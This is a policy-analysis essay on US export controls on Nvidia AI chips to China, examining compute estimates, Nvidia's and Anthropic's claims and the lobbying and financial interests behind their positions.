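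The remarks warrant caution for two reasons. They come from a leaked record of a May 2026 meeting, which an institution involved in the investment verified but DeepSeek has not confirmed, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026). Liang was also raising money, which gave him a reason to say that his company lacked only resources. DeepSeek took in more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, in the following weeks (界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026)). Still, he had said much the same for years, including when he wasn't looking for investors.

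Liang's comments in the same meeting also lend some support to Nvidia's argument, since he described a historic opportunity to replace foreign chips with domestic ones. A developer that is short of compute today can also be using the shortage to help build up Huawei.

The shortage is worst in training. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told Global Times that the H20s and H200s already in China could sustain companies' current operations for six to 12 months. He thought domestic chips could already do many of the tasks involved in running a finished model. He expected difficulty when companies needed thousands or tens of thousands of chips to work together for months to train their next flagship models. If he is right, licensed H200s matter more for training new models than for running the chatbots people already use.

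IFP calculates that the January 2026 rule could permit licensed sales of up to one million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make itself that year. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) puts unconstrained Chinese demand at $40 billion to $50 billion. The H200 is between six and seven times as powerful as the H20 when both are measured the same way. TechInsights gives the ratio as 13 because its H200 figure assumes a shortcut that skips half the calculations, while its H20 figure does not.

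### China's compute with and without 900,000 H200s

*Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an average of estimates from the Center for a New American Security that Huawei would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. It estimates that the American rule would allow sales of at most about 900,000 H200s. With those sales, China would gain the equivalent of about 1,290,000 H200s, or 3.3 times as much new compute as without them.

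The answer depends heavily on the starting point. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so the table can also use the other estimates. The last column replaces the 900,000 chips permitted with 110,000, roughly the most that Nvidia had sold under licence by October 2026.

| Starting point | No licensed H200s | With 900,000 | With 110,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's 2026 output, average cited in the essay | 390,000 | 1,290,000 (3.3 times) | 500,000 (1.3 times) |
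| Huawei's 2026 output, Epoch AI | 880,000 | 1,780,000 (2 times) | 990,000 (1.1 times) |
| Epoch AI's figure plus China's stock at the end of 2025 | 2,880,000 | 3,780,000 (1.3 times) | 2,990,000 (1.04 times) |

Opponents of the sales tend to quote the largest ratio, which covers one year's new supply and uses a low estimate of Huawei's output. The last row is a better guide to how much AI China could run in total, although it omits chips smuggled in 2026. New supply matters more for training, because a developer can put 50,000 new H200s in one building but can't easily gather 50,000 old chips from many owners.

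Sales at the permitted maximum would also have halved Nvidia's lead over China's new supply. Nvidia's expected output of 23 million H100-equivalents is 26 times Huawei's 880,000, but it is about 13 times the 1,780,000 China would have gained from Huawei's output and the maximum sales combined. The sales that took place made little difference to either ratio.

On compute alone, Nvidia's argument works only if its sales leave China with less compute in the long run. By the same figures, selling 900,000 H200s would do that only if it cut Huawei's later production by more than 900,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than Huawei was expected to make in all of 2026. Nvidia could reply that it cares more about which company's software the world uses, but wide use of Nvidia's software is a separate benefit from holding back China's AI.

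### Nearly level, yet dependent

Huang has said that China has all the chips it needs, and also that America should keep Chinese developers on American technology. Lutnick wanted them "addicted" to it. These positions are hard to reconcile. If China could do as well without American chips, cutting off the supply would do it little harm, and selling it chips would give the United States no leverage.

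The claims are consistent if "nearly level" refers to China's models and "dependent" refers to the chips and software its developers use to build them. On this reading, developers could switch to Huawei, but they would pay more for computing, have to rewrite their software and lose months, so they will put off the switch while they can buy from Nvidia. Chinese companies have kept buying Nvidia's chips, sometimes illegally and at about twice the American price, which fits this reading fairly well.

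Selling chips to China gives America leverage only if refusing to sell them would hurt China. Nvidia therefore can't claim this leverage and also say that the controls achieve nothing. Good Chinese models aren't strong evidence that the controls failed either, because Chinese developers built many of them on Nvidia chips they had bought, rented or smuggled.

Anthropic's position has a similar problem, because it describes a severe compute shortage in China, but Chinese models have not clearly fallen further behind in four years of export controls. Anthropic could reply that companies need less compute to follow the leaders than to lead. If so, a shortage may never lengthen China's lag, and supporters of the controls need other evidence that the controls work, such as Chinese companies limiting how much customers can use their models or training flagship models less often.

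### Data that could settle the causal question

When Nvidia halted sales to China in November 2026, the market lost roughly 80,000 H200s a quarter, equal in computing power to more than a third of Huawei's expected quarterly output. The halt helps test whether Nvidia had been taking sales away from Huawei. If it had, Huawei should now clear unsold stock or ship more chips than it had planned based on its memory supply. If Huawei was already selling everything it could make, its shipments should stay on their earlier path while prices and waiting times rise and developers postpone training.

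To tell which happened, researchers would need Huawei's monthly shipments, unsold stock and delivery times, and the HBM output of its Chinese suppliers. They would also need to know how much computing Chinese companies lost abroad, because BIS restricted rented compute in the same week that Nvidia announced its halt.

The effect on software will take longer to appear. Because BIS licensed H200s to specific customers, researchers could compare those companies with similar ones that got none, and see a year later how much of each company's training ran on Chinese chips. The comparison would be imperfect because the approved buyers may already have been keener on Nvidia. But if they moved to Huawei as fast as the other companies, selling them H200s did not keep them dependent on Nvidia.

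## How far money explains the positions

According to Hendrix, Warren said at the Senate hearing in December 2026 that Huang had spent years boosting Nvidia's profits "by putting America's national security at risk". Nvidia had made a similar accusation in May 2025, when it implied that Anthropic was manipulating regulators to win in AI. Money explains a fair amount of what Nvidia said, though the sales it hoped to make in China seem to have mattered more than its existing sales there. Money explains less of Anthropic's support for controls, which seems to predate the company's commercial reasons for wanting them.

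A financial interest is a good reason to check a claim, but the claim may still be true. If smuggling were rare, Nvidia would be right to say so and would also profit from saying it. Money becomes a plausible explanation for a company's claim if the claim changes when the company's interests do, without much new evidence, or if it goes beyond the evidence in the company's favor. Neither pattern would prove dishonesty, because people often sincerely believe what is good for their business.

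### What Nvidia stood to gain when it spoke

Huang made his two best-known denials at times when they could help Nvidia's sales to China. At the time of the first, in May 2025, Washington had just stopped H20 sales to China, and Nvidia wanted to resume them. At the time of the second, on 20 November 2025, the GAIN AI Act was still in the Senate's defence bill, and the administration had not yet approved the H200. Two weeks later Huang met Trump and Republican senators on the same day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* By then negotiators had left the act out of the defence bill, which Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called a "massive lobbying win". Trump announced the H200 sales five days after the meetings.

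The timing of Nvidia's denials proves little, though, because a denial at almost any point in 2025 or 2026 would have come shortly before a decision in Washington on a licence or a bill.

The fall in Nvidia's Chinese sales is a better test. Its AI-chip sales to China dropped from about a tenth of revenue in early 2025 to almost nothing that autumn, and were about 2 per cent a year later. If Huang was denying smuggling to protect current sales, he had much less reason to do so in November 2025 than in May, but he repeated the denial. Nvidia was still lobbying against the China provisions of the defence bill in September 2026.

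The hope of future sales fits this record much better. Huang valued the Chinese market at $50 billion a year, and Nvidia has the most to gain from a new licence when it is selling almost nothing there. Raising the chance of winning that market by one percentage point would be worth $500 million a year in expected revenue.

Nvidia's position changed most after the scandal of November 2026. Within a month it had stopped licensed shipments to China, announced compulsory tracking for foreign cloud companies, and said it trusted Congress to decide which chips it could sell. Huang also acknowledged smuggling. That might have been a response to new evidence that had come out that autumn, including a guilty plea in the Supermicro case. But the evidence had no bearing on whether American customers should get chips first, a principle Nvidia now supported, a year after fighting the GAIN AI Act.

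The directors, not Huang, made some of these changes. Nvidia announced the halt in shipments and the new board committee on 17 November, when Huang was out of the job and the board said it did not intend to bring him back. The compliance teams were to report directly to the committee (Tao and Chi, 2026, *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*). But Nvidia did not return to its old position when Huang came back six days later. By then it had little prospect of selling more chips to China soon, and opposing Congress had become more dangerous.

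Nvidia also made claims that went beyond the evidence and served its commercial interests. Huang said there was no evidence of "any" diversion, that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chips, and that China had all the chips it needed. Each claim made export controls look unnecessary or useless. His more careful estimate that Chinese models were about six months behind was roughly right, so it doesn't need a financial explanation.

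### Other explanations for Nvidia's claims

Huang may have worried less about losing sales in China than about Huawei growing strong enough there to compete everywhere else. That concern is still commercial, but it could be sincere, and it would explain why Nvidia wanted to keep Chinese customers even while paying the whole 25 per cent tariff on the H200. It does not explain the denials of smuggling, because smuggled Nvidia chips keep Chinese developers away from Huawei, and someone who worried only about Huawei would have had no reason to play down the smuggling.

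Legal caution explains some statements much better than others. Knowledge of a probable diversion can make a supplier liable, so Nvidia's lawyers would not want the chief executive to speculate about which customers were smugglers. But a cautious executive would have declined to comment rather than say there was no evidence of any diversion, because a single case would prove him wrong.

Huang's testimony in December 2026 looks far more like the work of lawyers. On 1 December he told House investigators in writing that "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge." In his statement for the Senate two days later, this became "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." Hanson points out that a finding of diversion would not necessarily contradict the second version. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified on 2 December, which may have given Huang's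 lawyers a new reason to narrow the wording.

Huang may also have believed what he said in 2025. If he trusted Megaspeed, that could explain a mistake about one company, if it was a mistake, but in May 2025 he was talking about the whole industry.

Jensen Huang's wealth could have made an honest mistake more likely, because someone with so much at stake can easily persuade himself that bad news about a customer is wrong. Forbes put his wealth at $169.9 billion in July 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of corporate influence on government. If most of that was Nvidia stock, every 1 per cent change in the share price changed his wealth by well over $1 billion.

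Hope of future sales best explains Nvidia's lobbying and the direction of Huang's exaggerations, and legal caution best explains his testimony. Huang could have had both motives and still believed what he said, so the pattern of his statements can't show whether he lied.

### Nvidia's lobbying and access

Nvidia spent very little on lobbying until 2025. Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* puts its federal spending at $640,000 in 2024 and $4.95 million in 2025, nearly eight times as much. The Revolving Door Project gives $4.97 million for 2025. Nvidia earned that much in about 12 minutes. Meta spent $26.3 million on lobbying that year, and Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.6 million.

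Nvidia spent $1.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, according to the data service Legis1, and $1.46 million in the fourth, according to Quiver Quantitative, which collects disclosures for investors. Nvidia (2026) reported $1.29 million for the first quarter of 2026. The table also gives Anthropic's spending in millions of dollars. Those figures come from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times, and from Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

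| Period | Nvidia | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.6 | About 1.3 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1.9 | At least 1.0 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.46 | – |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.29 | 1.56 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.25 | 1.97 |

Nvidia's lobbying spending peaked while it was negotiating H20 licences and the Senate was considering the GAIN AI Act, then fell after it got the outcomes it wanted on both the bill and the H200. We would expect this pattern if it were lobbying to protect sales, though five periods are limited evidence. By 2026 Anthropic was spending more on lobbying than Nvidia.

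Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, up 22 per cent from the second, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by POGO, a watchdog group. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while Stan's figures for the three companies add up to $4.4 million. POGO probably counts payments to outside lobbying firms differently, so its totals don't belong in the same table as Stan's.

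None of these figures shows how much Nvidia spent on lobbying about China. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 lists the Chip Security, AI OVERWATCH and Remote Access Security Acts, but the $1.29 million total also covered energy, competition policy, chip manufacturing and defence. American disclosure law doesn't require a company to divide its spending by subject or say whether it supports a bill.

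The largest published figure for lobbying spending is hard to use. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* describes a campaign costing nearly $10.5 million, which Teter helped run, partly through the Semiconductor Industry Association. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, subtracted the $4.97 million Nvidia spent in 2025 and the association's $1.82 million, and could not find the remaining $3.7 million in the filings. CBS may have also counted the first half of 2026, which would bring the total to about $10.2 million if the association spent as much in the second quarter as in the first. But the association also lobbied over the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip factories, so $10.5 million is too high for the campaign on China alone.

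Access to officials probably mattered more than the money. CBS's sources said Teter spoke several times a day with government officials, including Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The Revolving Door Project says Huang paid $1 million for dinner with Trump at Mar-a-Lago, travelled with him to the Middle East and Britain, and sits on his council of science advisers. It adds that Nvidia gave to Trump's inaugural fund and Huang to the new White House ballroom, but does not give the amounts. Nvidia promises in its policy on political activity to report its own political contributions twice a year.

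Nvidia did not get everything it wanted from this access. The administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and never licensed Blackwell for China. The government also had a financial interest in the sales it approved. A 25 per cent share of Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in one quarter would be about $600 million, more than 100 times what the company spent on lobbying in 2025. That is a small sum for the federal government, but it let Trump present the sales as a good deal for the taxpayer.

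### Anthropic's interests

Anthropic has several financial interests in the dispute, and they don't all favour the same position. This makes it easier to test how far money explains Anthropic's position than how far it explains Nvidia's.

| Interest | Position it would favour | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker Chinese competitors | Stricter controls | Its founders supported controls in 2021, before it had a product to sell |
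| More and cheaper chips for American buyers | The GAIN AI Act | Lobbied on the bill in 2025 |
| Revenue from Chinese-owned customers | Fewer restrictions on China | Cut those customers off in September 2025 |
| Nvidia's investment of up to $10 billion | A softer line on Nvidia's sales | Testified against H200 sales two weeks after the deal |

The strongest evidence that Anthropic's founders were sincere is a 2021 memo cited by Sleepy, whose commentary accuses Anthropic of a five-year campaign against Nvidia. According to the book Sleepy cites, by the journalist Kevin Roose, Dario Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark wrote the memo to recommend limits on exports of Nvidia's GPUs to China. They gave it to Ben Buchanan, who joined the White House that year and later became an adviser to Anthropic. Anthropic had no commercial model at the time, so it had no Chinese competitors for customers.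 The founders may have expected such competitors later, but fear of what China might do with powerful AI is a simpler explanation.

Nvidia's investment in Anthropic is the clearest test of how far money explains the positions. According to Sleepy, Nvidia promised on 18 November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, with up to a gigawatt of it running on Nvidia's systems. Anthropic did not soften its position after the deal. It testified against H200 sales in the Senate two weeks later, and Amodei made his nuclear-weapons comparison in January.

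But Anthropic is also partly owned by Amazon and Google, which compete with Nvidia by designing their own AI chips. Sleepy puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 per cent and Google's at 13.4 per cent. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business over ten years and at least $121 billion with Google's. This makes Nvidia's goodwill less important to Anthropic than it would be to a company with no other supplier. These ties don't clearly explain Anthropic's support for export controls, though. If Nvidia can't sell to China, it has more chips to sell to American customers, which means more competition for Amazon's and Google's chips.

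Anthropic changed its case for export controls as Chinese competition grew, giving more weight to distillation by 2026. The change suited its business, but it also followed new evidence from the fraudulent accounts on its own systems, so either commercial interest or the new evidence could explain it.

Anthropic's mistakes, like Nvidia's, tended to favor its own position. The customs anecdotes, the South Korean case and its reading of the DeepSeek founder's remarks all made the case for controls look stronger, whereas ordinary carelessness should sometimes have made it look weaker. But Anthropic had both a belief in controls and a financial interest in them, and either can produce this bias.

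### Anthropic's political spending

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). The lobbying group describes its purpose as "mitigating major AI risks", so the $40 million was not mainly about chips. Two former members of Congress founded it to oppose a group backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who want lighter regulation. Public First Action also supports two political action committees, which have funded candidates from both parties, according to 中财网's *Anthropic再捐2000万支持AI监管政策* (2026).

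Anthropic told reporters in July that its donation could not be used to influence any election, but money earmarked for lobbying frees other donors' money for campaigns. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Public First Action gave $3 million to a committee supporting Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who lost his primary.

Amodei has also donated $1 million directly to a pro-regulation super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, according to Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026). He and five employees together gave more than $2.2 million to Public First's super PAC, according to InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

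Sleepy suggests a link between this money and the chip bills, but the money can't explain why Senator Pete Ricketts or Warren took up the issue. Ricketts introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which he co-wrote, in December 2025, before a committee in the Public First network spent more than $260,000 to support him. That spending could help him keep his seat. Warren announced a Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act after meeting Amodei on 10 February 2026, two days before the first $20 million donation, but she had been backing the GAIN AI Act since 2025.

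Anthropic was more open about some of its lobbying than the rest. In the third quarter of 2025 it disclosed lobbying on BIS export controls and the GAIN AI Act, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Anthropic declined to comment when a House committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026, but Sleepy found the bill in Anthropic's lobbying report for that quarter.

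James Lewis, a former American diplomat, told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." This applies better to the safety tests Anthropic wants for all capable models than to chip controls. A small American start-up might struggle to afford the tests, whereas chip controls hinder DeepSeek and Moonshot but not OpenAI or Google. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's cheap models put pressure on Anthropic's prices, so Anthropic would probably benefit financially from the controls even if its founders didn't have money in mind.

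### Cloud companies and officials

Microsoft's positions match its interests more closely than Anthropic's do. Microsoft opposed the Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted its business abroad, and supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have helped it get chips. It could answer that it objected only to restrictions on friendly countries. That would make its positions consistent, but exempting friendly countries is also the policy that would have cost Microsoft the least. Amazon had similar reasons to want the GAIN AI Act.

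Some officials who decide these questions, or their families, have traded Nvidia shares. When NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, asked members of Congress about their disclosed trades, several denied any conflict of interest, and some said a spouse or financial adviser had made the trades without their knowledge. A spokesperson for Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, said McCaul had no advance knowledge of the trades. McCaul has argued for strong controls on AI chips, which would have been against his family's financial interest if it owned Nvidia shares. Companies more commonly gain access to lawmakers through former staff, and one of the five lobbyists in Nvidia's 2026 filing used to be McCaul's legislative director.

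It is harder to tell how far money explains the position of David Sacks, the White House adviser who urged senators to drop the GAIN AI Act. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, says Sacks sold some large holdings but that he and his investment firm kept more than 400 investments in AI-related companies. It does not quote a reply from him. Many of those companies probably need AI chips, so he may have had a financial interest in the bill passing.

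### Documents that could separate error from concealment

Nvidia's internal forecasts would be more useful evidence of Huang's motives than anything he says about them. The company has to predict demand from each region, and someone may have estimated how many chips sold in Southeast Asia would end up in China. If such an estimate reached Huang before May 2025, his denial would look like concealment. If the forecasters treated diversion as negligible, that would support his claim that he believed what he said. His briefing notes for the two Bloomberg interviews could show whether anyone warned him against making the denial.

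Nvidia's licence applications also matter because the export rules forbid false statements to BIS, whereas exaggerating to a journalist is usually legal. If, after Teter ordered the block on Megaspeed, Nvidia told officials in writing that it knew of no diversion, they could check that statement against the company's records. Lutnick may be able to say what Nvidia told him privately. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to Mollman and Feldman, and senators have discussed subpoenas for Nvidia's directors.

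Some of the best evidence may remain unavailable. Much of what Huang knew about Megaspeed came from Teter, a lawyer, so Nvidia could claim that their messages are privileged. It could make the same claim about the drafts of Huang's two December statements, which would show who narrowed the wording and when.

Anthropic could publish the 2021 memo, which would show whether its founders argued from national security alone or also mentioned competition. The terms of its gifts to Public First Action would show how strict the ban on election spending is. Drafts of the April 2025 blog post could show whether anyone noticed that the processors in the false belly were made for desktop computers. If an employee pointed this out and Anthropic published the example anyway, it too would need to explain why.
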